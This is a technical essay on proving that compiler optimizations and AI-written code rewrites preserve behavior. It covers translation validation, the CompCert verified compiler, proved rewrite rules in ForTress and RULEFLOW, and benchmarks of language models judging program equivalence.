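The four numbers are related by 53 = (173 AND 94) XOR 57. The general rule replaces them with C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ and requires that C₄ = (C₁ AND C₂) XOR C₃. The tool LPG uses a model to suggest such relations, remove unnecessary conditions and extend the rule to other widths, and a checker tests the results. LPG generalized 90 of 102 real optimizations. Of the 81 that involved only integers, it generalized 74, while Hydra, a search-based tool built on Souper, generalized 35.

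Someone then has to implement the rule in the compiler, in C++. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) introduces PeepholeBench, a benchmark that tests coding agents on this task. An Alive2 proof of the rule doesn't cover the C++ code. The proof compares two small IR functions that a person or a model wrote to represent the rule, and the LLVM project tells contributors not to expect the finished code to transform the IR in the proof. The division rule, for instance, applies in the compiler only when C is a constant, while the proof has to treat C as a variable. If the C++ omits the check that C is not 1, the compiler is wrong even though the proof is still valid.

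## Checking loops, memory and whole functions by translation validation

The gap between a proved rule and the C++ code that implements it matters less if a tool checks every program the compiler produces. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed this in *Translation Validation* (1998). They leave the compiler itself unproved, and after each run a separate tool tries to prove that the new target program refines the source.

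Their practical reason was that every change to a compiler, even a minor one, means redoing any proof about it, which discourages developers from improving the compiler. A validator avoids this because it checks only the input and output of one run. The argument is even stronger for language models, since nobody knows how to prove that a model will always write correct code.

Pnueli and colleagues built a tool with an analyzer that searches for a proof or a counterexample, and a much simpler proof checker that checks any proof the analyzer finds. They used it on control programs translated from the SIGNAL language into C. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the idea to GCC, a widely used C compiler, by comparing the program's IR before and after each round of optimization.

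These programs contain loops that may run any number of times, so a single fixed-length formula can't describe them. Translation validators therefore split both programs into loop-free stretches.

### A loop that halves 1,024 numbers

Suppose the source halves every element of an array by division, and an AI proposes a target that uses a right shift:

```
source:  for (i = 0; i < 1024; i++)  a[i] = a[i] / 2;
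target:  for (j = 0; j < 1024; j++)  b[j] = b[j] >> 1;
```

The arrays `a` and `b` start with the same contents. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose *matching points*, which are pairs of places where the two executions should correspond. Here they are the start, the top of the loop (where each program tests whether to continue) and the end.
2. Guess an *invariant* for each pair, a statement that holds every time the two programs reach those points. At the top of the loop, the guess is that i = j and that the two arrays have the same contents.
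3. Prove that every stretch between matching points preserves the invariants. Between the start and the top of the loop, both counters become 0 and the arrays don't change. For one pass around the loop, the solver has to show that the programs either both continue or both stop, and that x / 2 = x >> 1 for every x. When both stop, the arrays are still the same.
4. Conclude by induction. The invariant holds on the first visit to the top of the loop and every pass preserves it, so it holds on every visit, including the last.

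Necula calls the list of matching points and their invariants a *simulation relation*. Each stretch between matching points is free of loops, so an SMT solver can check it like any short rewrite. The proof uses 1,024 only to show that both programs stop together. It would work equally well for a billion elements, or for a length known only at run time.

The proof succeeds for unsigned numbers, because the shift and the division always agree, but it fails for signed numbers. Division in C rounds toward zero, so −3 / 2 gives −1, but a right shift that preserves the sign rounds down, so −3 >> 1 gives −2. The solver can't prove the step for one pass around the loop and returns a counterexample such as x = −3. The two operations disagree on every odd negative number, which is a quarter of all 32-bit values. Compilers that use a shift here add 1 to negative numbers first.

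A step can fail even when the rewrite is correct. Suppose the signed version has a precondition that no element is negative. The rewrite is now correct, but the solver still returns −3, because nothing in the invariant rules out a negative element at the top of the loop. The proof succeeds once the invariant includes this condition, which is true at the start and remains true after halving. So before rejecting a rewrite, a reviewer should check that an allowed input leads to the values the solver returned.

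### How Necula's validator found the matches

The matching points are obvious in the halving loop, but finding them in real compiled code takes most of the effort. Necula thought the compiler should ideally supply them, but he didn't want to modify GCC, so his validator guesses which branches in the two versions correspond. It compares the order of function calls and uses clues in GCC's IR, such as each instruction's serial number, which usually survives optimization.

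The validator also needs the algebraic rules GCC uses. In one of Necula's examples, the source computes g × i + 3 on each iteration, while the target keeps a running value r and adds g to it each time. The invariant is r = g × i + 3, and one iteration preserves it because g × (i + 1) + 3 = (g × i + 3) + g. The proof assumes that writing to the array never changes g. That could be false if the program writes past the end of the array, but GCC relies on the same assumption.

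Necula ran the validator while compiling GCC itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). In the GCC run, the share of proof conditions it could not settle ranged from 0.01% for reordering instructions to 3.5% for removing repeated computations. A function can have hundreds of conditions, so even these small shares led to false alarms in about 10% of functions for some optimizations. Checking a round of optimization took about four times as long as the optimization itself.

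The validator flagged two known bugs in an older version of GCC. One was in loop unrolling, which copies a loop's body several times so that the program checks less often whether to continue. The validator could not handle unrolling in general, and it reported this bug along with three false alarms in a program of only 100 lines.

### When the target restructures the loop

Unrolling is difficult because it breaks the one-to-one match between iterations. If the target halves four elements per iteration, it finishes in 256 iterations while the source takes 1,024. After one iteration of each, the source has changed one element and the target four, so the arrays differ and the old invariant no longer holds. The proof has to pair four source iterations with one target iteration. If the length is not a multiple of four, the proof also has to account for the leftover elements.

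A *product program* expresses such a pairing by running source and target together, in an order that makes them reach their matching points at the same time. It is then often enough to show that the two have done the same thing so far. Running one program to completion before the other would also be valid, but the proof would need a full description of what each loop does.

*Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) uses test runs to find the pairing. In one example, both programs flip every bit in an array. The source handles one element at a time, while the target handles two, after first dealing with a single element if the length is odd. The tool runs both programs on the same inputs and records the state after each step. It then guesses a simple equation relating a variable in each program, and pairs the moments when that equation holds.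 In this example, the equation holds when both programs have reached the same position in the array. Between matches on a five-element array, the source takes one iteration, then two, then two more.

The tool also uses the recorded states to guess invariants. It lists statements that were true at every match, such as "the number of elements left in the target is the length minus i." It then assumes that all of them hold at the start of each stretch, tries to prove that each still holds at the end, and drops those it can't prove. It repeats this until it can prove all the remaining statements.

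A solver then checks that the pairing covers everything the two programs can do. At the top of the loop, for example, it must rule out one program stopping while the other continues. The tool also checks that neither program can loop forever while the other takes no steps. These checks apply to all inputs, so unrepresentative tests may prevent the tool from finding a proof, but they can't make it accept a wrong rewrite.

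Churchill and colleagues tested the tool on 28 functions from a benchmark suite for vectorizing compilers. They compared lightly optimized machine code with the most heavily optimized output of two compilers, GCC and Clang, which gave 56 pairs. The tool proved 55 of them equivalent and ran out of time on the other. The median proof took 45 hours of processor time and cost about $0.45 on rented machines, while the longest took 1,166 hours and cost $11.66. To keep the problem manageable, they replaced floating-point numbers with integers and assumed that different arrays don't overlap in memory.

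The result for `strlen`, a C library function that measures the length of a text, is closer to the case of an AI rewrite. A programmer had optimized the checked version by hand to read eight characters at a time. The tool proved it equivalent to a simple loop that reads one character at a time, taking 3.3 minutes on a single core. The fast version can read a few bytes past the end of the text. This is harmless on the processors in question because those bytes always lie in the same page of memory, but the proof does not show this, since it does not model the crash that an illegal read would cause.

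The method fails when the target changes the order of an unlimited number of memory writes. Swapping an inner and an outer loop, merging two loops, and processing a large array in blocks all do this. Halfway through, the two memories may differ in thousands of places, but the tool's invariants can only describe memories that match everywhere except at a few listed locations. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* uses induction over matching points only for optimizations that preserve a program's structure, and has specialized rules for those that change it.

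### What a bounded check guarantees

A *bounded check* avoids invariants by replacing each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignoring any execution that would need more. The resulting code has no loops, so a solver can handle it directly. Alive2 treats loops this way.

If the check succeeds, the target refines the source on every allowed input for which neither program needs more than k iterations of any loop. The guarantee doesn't cover other inputs, so the check can pass even if the target loops forever on an input where the source finishes quickly.

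The halving loop always needs 1,024 iterations, so no execution completes within a bound of 8, and even the incorrect signed version has no counterexample there. A well-designed checker warns about this instead of reporting success. The problem is harder to notice when the array length varies. Suppose the target handles 16 elements at a time and leaves any remainder to a simple loop. A bound of 8 covers only arrays of up to 8 elements, which never reach the 16-element code, so the check would pass even if that code were completely wrong.

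Churchill and colleagues call bounded reasoning about loops unsound, which is fair if someone presents the result as a proof for all inputs. A bounded check is still much stronger than a test suite because it covers every possible value within the bound, and it is good at finding errors. A certificate should include the bound and the longest input it covers next to the verdict.

### The seL4 binary

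Translation validation has also worked on a complete piece of critical software, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system. Researchers had already proved that seL4's C code meets its specification, but that proof did not cover the compiler, which could still have introduced errors. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, extended the proof from about 9,500 lines of C to the 11,736 machine instructions that unmodified GCC produced.

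They translated both the C code and the binary into a simple common language of assignments, branches and function calls. For the C code, they started from the same mathematical model used in the earlier proof. For the binary, a tool extracted each function's effect from a detailed formal model of ARM processors and proved the extraction accurate. Two SMT solvers then helped prove that the binary refines the C code.

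Both proofs use the same model of the C code, so GCC need not follow the official C standard as long as its output refines that model. Refinement alone would allow the binary to misbehave wherever the source has undefined behavior. The earlier proof rules this out by showing that seL4 never performs certain operations that C leaves undefined, such as following a null pointer. A company porting ordinary C code rarely has such a proof.

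Sewell and colleagues covered every function from the earlier proof at GCC's first optimization level. At the second level, which seL4 normally uses, they proved most of the functions without loops. Using the first level instead made system calls 15–20% slower. The proof does not cover the hand-written assembly code or the memory accesses that control hardware directly. Researchers at Trustworthy Systems later built a similar toolchain for 64-bit RISC-V processors.

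### From LLVM IR to ARM instructions

Many checks, including R2C2's comparison of C with Rust, stop at LLVM IR, so their results hold for the final program only if the compiler translates the IR correctly. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) built arm-tv to check LLVM's translation of IR into 64-bit ARM instructions. The part of LLVM that does this also optimizes the code, and together with the equivalent parts for other processors it contains about a million lines of C++.

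The tool arm-tv translates the ARM code back into LLVM IR, simplifies the result with LLVM's own optimizer, and uses Alive2 to check whether it refines the original IR. This translation must preserve the exact behavior of each ARM instruction. For example, dividing by zero is undefined in LLVM IR but gives 0 on ARM, so a single ARM division becomes nine LLVM instructions that handle the special cases. The tool also checks the rules that let separately compiled functions work together, such as which registers a function must restore before it returns.

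Berger and colleagues found 45 previously unknown cases in which LLVM produced incorrect code, 39 of which its developers have fixed. One involved replacing a single byte in a group of 16. If the position was out of range, LLVM IR allowed the resulting group to contain anything, but the ARM code wrote the byte to the address the position implied, which could be in unrelated memory. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. The corrected code keeps only the last four bits of the position, so the write always stays inside the group.

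The team found most of the bugs by running arm-tv on randomly generated or randomly altered programs. It found none when run on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of realistic programs. Those programs were also much harder for it to check, even with ten minutes of processor time per function.

| Functions from | Number | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM's test suite | 232,981 | 3.1% |
| SPEC CPU 2017 | 87,738 | 40% |

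Many of the SPEC functions are long and use pointers heavily. In LLVM IR, a pointer belongs to a particular block of memory, so the solver can ignore most other blocks, but in machine code a pointer is a number that could refer to any address. Other functions got no verdict because they used features the tool does not support, such as exceptions. When the tool did reach a verdict, it had checked loops only up to a limited number of iterations.

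One of the 45 cases came from an unclear rule about how to pass a true-or-false value to a function. Two parts of LLVM implemented the rule differently, and arm-tv followed one version and flagged the other. LLVM's developers decided that the flagged version was right, so they changed the other part of LLVM, and the team changed arm-tv. The solver had worked correctly, but it had checked the code against the wrong rule.

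### Local variables whose addresses matter

A function's local variables often live on the *stack*, an area of memory that grows when a function needs space and shrinks when it returns. C has separate named variables, while machine code has one stack and a register that holds its current end. To compare the two, a validator must work out which part of the stack holds each variable. Earlier validators for machine code avoided this problem by assuming that programs never use the addresses of local variables.

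Dynamo, the tool Rose and Bansal present in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation* (2024), removes that assumption. One of their examples computes Fibonacci numbers in a local array of n + 2 elements, where n is known only when the program runs. The compiled code makes room for the array by subtracting a computed amount from the stack register. Dynamo annotates the machine code at that point to mark this stretch of the stack as holding the array, and adds another annotation where the program frees the space. The product program then has to pair these allocations and deallocations with those in the source, in the same order.

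Dynamo checked C functions of more than 100 lines against more than 200 machine instructions, including code with heavily optimized loops. Its proofs assume that the stack never runs out of space. A rewrite that uses far more stack than the original can therefore pass the check and still crash on a large input.

### What carries over to AI rewrites

As with short rewrites, the proof does not depend on who or what wrote the target. Sewell argued in his 2017 thesis that translation validation is flexible because it can cover many complex transformations without treating each one separately.

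Knowing the compiler mostly helped with finding the matching points and invariants. Pnueli and colleagues acknowledged "very strong assumptions" about their code generator, which always produced one endless loop with the same sequence of stages. Necula relied on GCC's serial numbers and could inspect the program after each round of optimization, which changed little. An AI usually delivers one large change with no record of intermediate steps. False alarms are also harder to handle with AI rewrites, because engineers can learn a compiler's usual patterns, but a model may restructure every program differently.

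The method of Churchill and colleagues is best suited to AI-written rewrites because it needs only the two programs and some test inputs. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (2025) points out that test suites are rarely available when a model reconstructs source code from a binary, and that good inputs are hard to generate for complicated data structures. However, a company rewriting its own working software usually has tests already.

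A model can also supply the matching points and invariants along with the code, as Necula wanted compilers to do. Bad suggestions can't get a wrong rewrite accepted if the checker proves every condition, including that no pair of paths is missing. It also helps to ask the model for a series of small rewrites instead of one large one, which works because refinement is transitive.

Translation validation still can't certify some rewrites. If a model replaces one sorting algorithm with another, the two programs' intermediate states may have nothing useful in common. The proof then has to show separately that each program sorts correctly, which is much more work. Moving work between functions is also a problem, because Necula's validator, arm-tv and Dynamo all compare one function at a time. A developer who wants a certificate should therefore tell the model to keep the existing functions, with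 the same arguments and results, and change only their bodies.

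## Proving the rewriter itself: CompCert and verified rewrite rules

Translation validation needs a new check for every new target, and any of those checks may time out. A developer can avoid these repeated checks by proving the rewriter correct once, for every program it accepts. A French team did this for CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, although Pnueli and colleagues had considered such proofs too laborious for compilers that keep changing. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Xavier Leroy, 2009) describes how the team built the compiler and its proof in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq.

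### What the theorem guarantees

CompCert is a *verified compiler*, meaning that it comes with a machine-checked proof that its output refines its input for every program it accepts. Write Comp(S) = OK(C) when the compiler turns a program S into assembly code C without reporting an error. Then, for all S and C:

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and no execution of S has undefined behavior, then Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S).

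The first condition lets the compiler reject a program, as CompCert does, for example, when a function has more than 4 GB of local variables. Leroy points out that a compiler rejecting every program would also satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show whether a verified compiler is useful.

The second condition is a familiar problem for old C code, but CompCert makes it easier to meet. Its semantics defines the result of some operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed addition that overflows. Following a null pointer or reading past the end of an array is still undefined, and the theorem doesn't cover programs that do either.

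The theorem requires only inclusion because a compiler may make choices that the language leaves open. For example, if a program computes f() + g() and both functions print something, C allows either to run first.

CompCert's *Context and motivations* lists what counts as observable: whether and how the program ends, its calls to input and output functions such as `printf`, and its accesses to "volatile" variables, which C programs use to communicate with hardware. Running time and memory use don't count. Anything proved about the C program's observable behavior therefore also holds for the assembly code, which was the main reason for building CompCert.

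### Simulating the source, one step at a time

The proof for each stage of the compiler is a *forward simulation*. It defines which states of the source and target programs correspond. It then shows that, starting from corresponding states, whenever the source takes a step, the target can take some number of steps, with the same input and output, and reach a state that corresponds to the source's new one. This is the same induction as for the loop that halved 1,024 numbers, but the invariant has to work for every program the compiler might receive, so the proof has a case for each kind of instruction.

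A forward simulation shows that every behavior of the source is also a behavior of the target, which is the reverse of what the theorem requires. Leroy proves this direction because it is much easier. One source instruction may become five target instructions, and a proof in the other direction would have to match a source state to the target's state after only three of them.

The result can be turned around because the target is deterministic, which means that it has only one possible behavior for given responses from the outside world:

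1. The source has some behavior B, which involves no undefined behavior.
2. By the forward simulation, the target can also behave as B.
3. The target has only one behavior, so that behavior is B.
4. Everything the target can do is therefore something the source could do.

Without determinism, a target that chose at random between the right answer and a crash would pass, because it *can* give the right answer.

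Some optimizations delete instructions, so a step in the source program may correspond to no steps in the target. A proof that allows this could match a source program that loops forever with a target that has stopped. Lecture slides from LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, describe how an "anti-stuttering measure" prevents this. The proof assigns each state a value that must decrease whenever the source takes a step and the target doesn't. In the simplest version, the value is a whole number that can't go below zero, so the source can't keep running forever without the target taking a step.

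In 2009, CompCert had 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. Leroy's team proved each pass correct separately and then combined the proofs, which works because refinement is transitive. If any pass reports an error, so does the whole compiler. They used more intermediate languages than a conventional compiler does because small steps between clearly defined languages were easier to prove correct.

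CompCert's developers wrote the verified parts of the compiler in Coq's own programming language, so the theorem is about the compiler's actual code. When LLVM developers prove a rule with Alive2 and then implement it in C++, the proof does not cover the C++ code.

### Untrusted code that picks the registers

Some of CompCert's code has no proof, including part of register allocation, where the compiler decides which temporary values go into the processor's few registers. Suppose the source computes (a + b) × 2 − a, with a = 5 and b = 3, and the target has two registers, R1 and R2, which initially hold a and b.

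| Source | Value | Target | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 = a + b | 8 | R2 = R1 + R2 | 5 | 8 |
| t2 = t1 × 2 | 16 | R2 = R2 × 2 | 5 | 16 |
| t3 = t2 − a | 11 | R1 = R2 − R1 | 11 | 16 |

Leroy's invariant is that every *live* source variable, meaning one whose current value the program may still use, equals the register assigned to it. An invariant covering all source variables would fail after the first line, when b is still 3 in the source but its register, R2, holds 8. The target is still correct because nothing reads b again.

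Two variables that are live at the same time generally need different registers. If t1 shared R1 with a, the first line would overwrite a with 8, and the final result would be 16 − 8 = 8 instead of 11. Finding a good assignment is a hard search problem known as graph coloring, and the usual shortcuts are difficult to prove correct. Since checking an assignment is easy, Leroy's team left the search code unproved and wrote a small checker in Coq, which they proved correct. The checker verifies that conflicting variables have different locations and that integers and floating-point numbers go into the right kind of register. If the check fails, compilation stops.

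Leroy calls such a checker a *verified validator*. In general, it is a function with a proof that, for all S and C:

if Validate(S, C) = true, then C refines S.

Any compiler becomes a verified compiler if it passes each result through a verified validator and reports an error when the validator rejects it. The CompCert team used this approach for instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions to suit the processor, and for lazy code motion, which moves calculations to avoid repeating them. In 2013, CompCert also adopted a new register allocator that is checked this way.

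Verified validation is the part of CompCert that best suits an AI rewriter, because the validator's result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the target. Unlike with Alive2, a reviewer also doesn't have to trust the checker's own code. But the coloring checker is simple because it only has to check one specific kind of change. A validator for arbitrary AI rewrites would still need matching points and invariants.

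CryptOpt, introduced in 2023, shows how well this can work in a narrow field. It makes random changes to the assembly code of cryptographic routines, times each version on the processor that will run it, and keeps the faster ones. An equivalence checker proved correct in Coq then compares the result with the output of Fiat Cryptography, a code generator with its own correctness proof. According to slides from the Lambda Days conference, Chrome and Firefox use Fiat Cryptography's code for small but important parts of their encrypted connections.

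CryptOpt's code is significantly faster than what GCC or Clang produces from the same high-level programs, and the proof covers everything from the mathematical description to the x86-64 instructions. As with STOKE, a language model could replace the random search. The routines are unusually easy to check, though, because they are straight-line integer arithmetic without loops. (Whether such code leaks secrets through its running time is a separate question.)

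### What the proof cost, and how fast the code is

The 2009 version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler made up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proof 76%. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, later put the total at 100,000 lines and six person-years. That is a lot of work for a compiler that Leroy describes as textbook technology from the early 1990s.

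On a small set of test programs, CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as unoptimized code from GCC 4.0.1. It was 7% slower than GCC's code at the first optimization level and 12% slower at the second. GCC has improved much since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the gap today. But they show that a compiler can be proved correct without producing slow code.

Leroy reports that makers of safety-critical software often turned off all optimizations and reviewed the assembly code by hand, a much slower process that CompCert replaces for some users. At the beginning of 2026, CompCert was qualified for a flight computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* describes this as the first time that developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a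 compiler. The credit lets them drop, reduce or automate some of the checks that the aviation standard DO-178C requires. A 2018 paper by Leroy, Blazy and engineers from AbsInt and the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen describes an earlier use in another safety-critical product.

### Six years of processor time against CompCert

The best independent evidence comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that end by printing a checksum of their global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong.

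This works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior. Unspecified behavior lets the compiler choose between several options. Csmith avoids both kinds of behavior by analyzing each program while generating it and adding checks, such as a wrapper around any addition that might overflow.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, so the compiled program treated 1 as larger.

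Yang and colleagues found wrong-code errors in CompCert too, but they were outside the proved part. Six were in the front end, which reads C code and prepares it for the verified passes. For example, CompCert got the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)` wrong because it treated the numbers as unsigned. Two other errors produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof didn't rule this out because the formal definition of PowerPC assembly omitted the size limit, but the assembler caught the error.

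Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end. The researchers then tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which this was true, and it had none of the optimization bugs they had found in all the others.

CompCert still has unproved parts, such as assembling and linking, but the proof clearly eliminated the errors it was meant to eliminate. The remaining errors were in places that a careful reader of the theorem would have known to check.

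Another unproved part is the ordinary compiler used to compile CompCert itself. CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of ML, avoids this gap. In 2014, Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produced machine code for the compiler and a proof that the machine code is correct. People had already proved the compiler correct, so this proof is not circular.

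### Why a language model can't have the same theorem

A language model with fixed weights is also a program, so in principle someone could state CompCert's theorem about it, but proving it would be harder. CompCert's proof can cover addition as a separate case because a programmer wrote code for that case. A model has no such code, so how it translates an addition depends on billions of weights set by training and can change with the surrounding text.

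The theorem would also be false for current models, since a single wrong output disproves it. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translating Fortran, an old language still common in science, into Python. Fortran's `ANINT` rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. Python's `np.round` looks equivalent but rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. Both turn 1.5 into 2 and agree on everything that isn't a half, so tests easily miss the difference. In a widely used program for simulating materials, this difference changed three results from −4 to 4.

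Dai and colleagues gave 50 code snippets that used `ANINT` or a related function to two versions of Claude Opus. On average, version 4.6 got 46.5 wrong and version 5.5 got 34.5 wrong. The snippets were chosen to be tricky, so the error rate on ordinary code is much lower. A better model makes such errors rarer but does not eliminate them.

### Models that write rules instead of programs

Developers can avoid this problem by having the model propose general rewrite rules. Someone proves each rule correct once, and a simple program without a language model applies them. The proof then covers every use of the rule, including in future programs.

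*RULEFLOW* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labor without the proofs. It speeds up Python code that uses pandas, a library for working with tables. GPT-4.1 proposed 4,138 rewrites of code from 199 public notebooks. On randomly generated tables, 2,639 gave the same results as the original code, and 235 of those were also clearly faster. A model then searched for counterexamples, and 157 rewrites remained. Other model calls turned 120 of these into general rules with preconditions.

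The team then read the 120 rules and discarded 32 as incorrect. Some failed on tables with missing values, which real data often has. The automatic tests had checked specific rewrites, and turning a correct rewrite into a general rule can introduce errors. Singh and colleagues did not attempt proofs because neither Python nor pandas has a formal semantics.

One of their example rules shows what a proof attempt might have turned up. It replaces

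`df = df.drop(['name'], axis=1)`

with `df.pop('name')`. Both remove the column "name" from the table `df`, and the second can be more than a hundred times faster because it doesn't copy the table. The precondition checks that `df` is a table and has that column. But suppose an earlier line says `backup = df`, which makes both names refer to the same table. The original code creates a new table and leaves `backup` alone, while the faster version deletes the column from `backup` too. A proof would have failed until someone added a condition that no other name refers to the table.

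### ForTress and its 188 audits

ForTress adds the proofs. Each of its rules has a pattern to match in the Fortran code, a *guard* that restricts where the rule applies, and the Python code to produce. If no rule matches, the translator prompts a model for a new rule and then starts again.

For each rule, a model writes a formal statement that the Python and Fortran code give the same result, and tries to prove it in Lean. If it can't, it looks for a counterexample. For the rule that turned `ANINT` into `np.round`, the model proved the statement false with the counterexample 2.5, then wrote a corrected rule and proved it. Another faulty rule handled powers of integers. Fortran computes 2 to the power −1 as 0, because it keeps the result an integer, while Python gives 0.5. Without the proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 kept the wrong version.

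Dai and colleagues applied ForTress to 15 scientific programs. It translated 1,015 of the 1,021 routines that their benchmarks used, and the results matched those of the original Fortran bit for bit on every test. The 193 rules led to 188 audit records, each covering one translation decision.

| Result of the audit | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved under the stated assumptions | 80 |
| Proved only under additional conditions | 41 |
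| Needs a larger formal model or an outside guarantee | 25 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

Only 80 of the 188 records, or 43%, therefore support a rule without further conditions. The 41 conditional proofs rely on an extra condition that the rule doesn't enforce. In Fortran, for example, the array section a(1:-1) is empty, but Python counts negative positions from the end, so the translated code may select real elements. The proof assumes that this never happens. Anyone using the proof in a certificate has to add that condition to the guard or show that the program always meets it.

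The proofs also use exact real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In exact arithmetic, adding 0.5 to a nonnegative number and rounding down correctly computes `ANINT`. On a computer, this method gives 1 instead of 0 for the largest 64-bit floating-point number below 0.5, because the sum is rounded to exactly 1. Dai and colleagues saw Opus 5.5 propose this translation. It could be proved correct for nonnegative inputs in their exact model, so the bit-for-bit tests are still necessary.

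People also have to check that the formal definitions describe Fortran and Python correctly, and that each statement matches the rule in the translator. This took about one person-week. In LLVM, too, a proved rule may differ from the C++ code that implements it.

Rules also save money because the model doesn't have to solve the same problem twice. Model use cost $960 with ForTress, compared with $1,721 when Opus 5.5 translated everything directly. When the team held back each program in turn and used only rules learned from the others, those rules covered more than 90% of the uses in 14 of the 15 programs.

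### E-graphs and compilers that prove themselves easy to check

When an optimizer has many proved rules, the order in which it applies them can affect which simplifications it finds. Take x × 2 / 2 again, for 8-bit numbers below 128. If one rule replaces x × 2 with a shift, a second rule that cancels "× 2 / 2" no longer matches. An *e-graph* avoids this by storing many versions of an expression at once and grouping the ones known to be equal. The shift and the multiplication stay in the same group, so the second rule still applies, and the optimizer can then pick the most efficient version. If every rule has a proof, the result is correct however the search applied them.

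A plain e-graph is safe only for rules that work in both directions, because its groups record equality. Many compiler rules are valid in only one direction. For example, with a no-overflow flag instead of the precondition, x × 2 / 2 may become x, but x may not become x × 2 / 2. Putting both expressions in one group would allow the invalid step too.

In *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs*, Chlipala (2026) argues that building programs step by step with proven rewrite rules is an important alternative to how people now use AI coding agents. He has described examples from tensor programs, digital hardware and cryptography. His newest work, with Dustin Jamner and Tilek Askerbekov, uses e-graphs to prove compilers correct. Their tool takes the definition of a compiler for a language new to the tool and proves the compiler correct without hints. Chlipala believes it is the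 first general tool to do this.

The tool works for compilers of functional languages that translate a program through a series of typed stages. One such stage removes ordinary returns. A function `square(x)` that returns x * x becomes `square(x, k)`, which passes x * x to another function, `k`, that carries on with the rest of the program. Chlipala says clearly that GCC and Clang aren't built this way. For compilers that are, though, the tool could replace much of the extensive labor that CompCert required. An AI could then write a new compiler stage instead of rewriting programs one at a time. Because the stage would be ordinary code, the tool could try to prove it correct.

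### Rewrites that no rule covers

A rule has to match a pattern, so it can't easily make some of the changes that make AI rewrites attractive, such as replacing a slow algorithm with a better one or reorganizing how a whole program stores its data. Many rules are also rarely useful. Of the 88 rules that Singh and colleagues kept, 64 never matched anything in their 102 test notebooks, although at least one rule applied in 88 of the notebooks.

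The speedup from rewrite rules depends on the level at which they work. The missed LLVM optimizations that LPO found barely changed benchmark times, but a single line of pandas can copy millions of values, so a rule that changes one line may save most of a program's running time. Teams that want fast code with proofs should therefore look first for rules about slow library calls, although these operations least often have a formal semantics.

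For the remaining changes, a team can use proved rules where they apply and check the rest of the steps with a validator. But all the steps must use the same definition of behavior. For example, a rule proved for exact real numbers can't be combined with a check of floating-point machine code, even if both are correct.

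## Letting an AI write the proof and a machine check it

A rewrite that no proved rule covers needs its own proof, and finding the invariants for that proof used to take an expert. Language models can now do much of that work. Their answers have not been reliable enough to certify equivalence without a proof, although simply asking a model whether two programs behave the same would be easier.

### Asking a model for a verdict

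*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 models could tell if two programs were equivalent, using 2,400 pairs in six categories. Half of the pairs in each category were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall score, 78.0%.

| How the two programs differ | Best model | Average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables (Python) | 91.5% | 76.4% |
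| Instructions rewritten by the superoptimizer STOKE (x86-64) | 84.5% | 65.8% |
| Different algorithms (Python) | 84.2% | 67.3% |
| Different algorithms and renamed variables (Python) | 83.2% | 67.0% |
| Removed code (C) | 68.8% | 47.9% |
| Restructured loops in GPU programs (CUDA) | 62.3% | 52.4% |

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the kinds of mistakes they made are still instructive. On the GPU programs, o3-mini correctly identified 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. It tended to call heavily restructured programs different even when they were equivalent. The 90.5% is less reassuring than it looks because Li and colleagues built the non-equivalent pairs from unrelated programs.

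They also tested a subtler error by taking a pair that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent and making two broken versions, each missing one of the two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. Without these commands, a thread may read data before it is ready or overwrite data another thread still needs. o3-mini judged both broken versions equivalent to the original.

In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2026), Oza, Govil and colleagues introduced CETBench, a benchmark built from programs that solve the same task or different tasks. They pick two programs and apply a random series of predefined changes, producing both equivalent and non-equivalent pairs. They found that simple changes can cause models to make mistakes.

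### Right verdicts with wrong arguments

Current models give better verdicts, but a verdict alone gives a reviewer nothing to check. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models for verdicts and, separately, for proofs that software could check. They used 100 pairs of small programs, each written in two invented languages. One language replaces familiar symbols such as + and < with unusual ones. The other also reverses every condition, so a loop keeps running while its condition is false.

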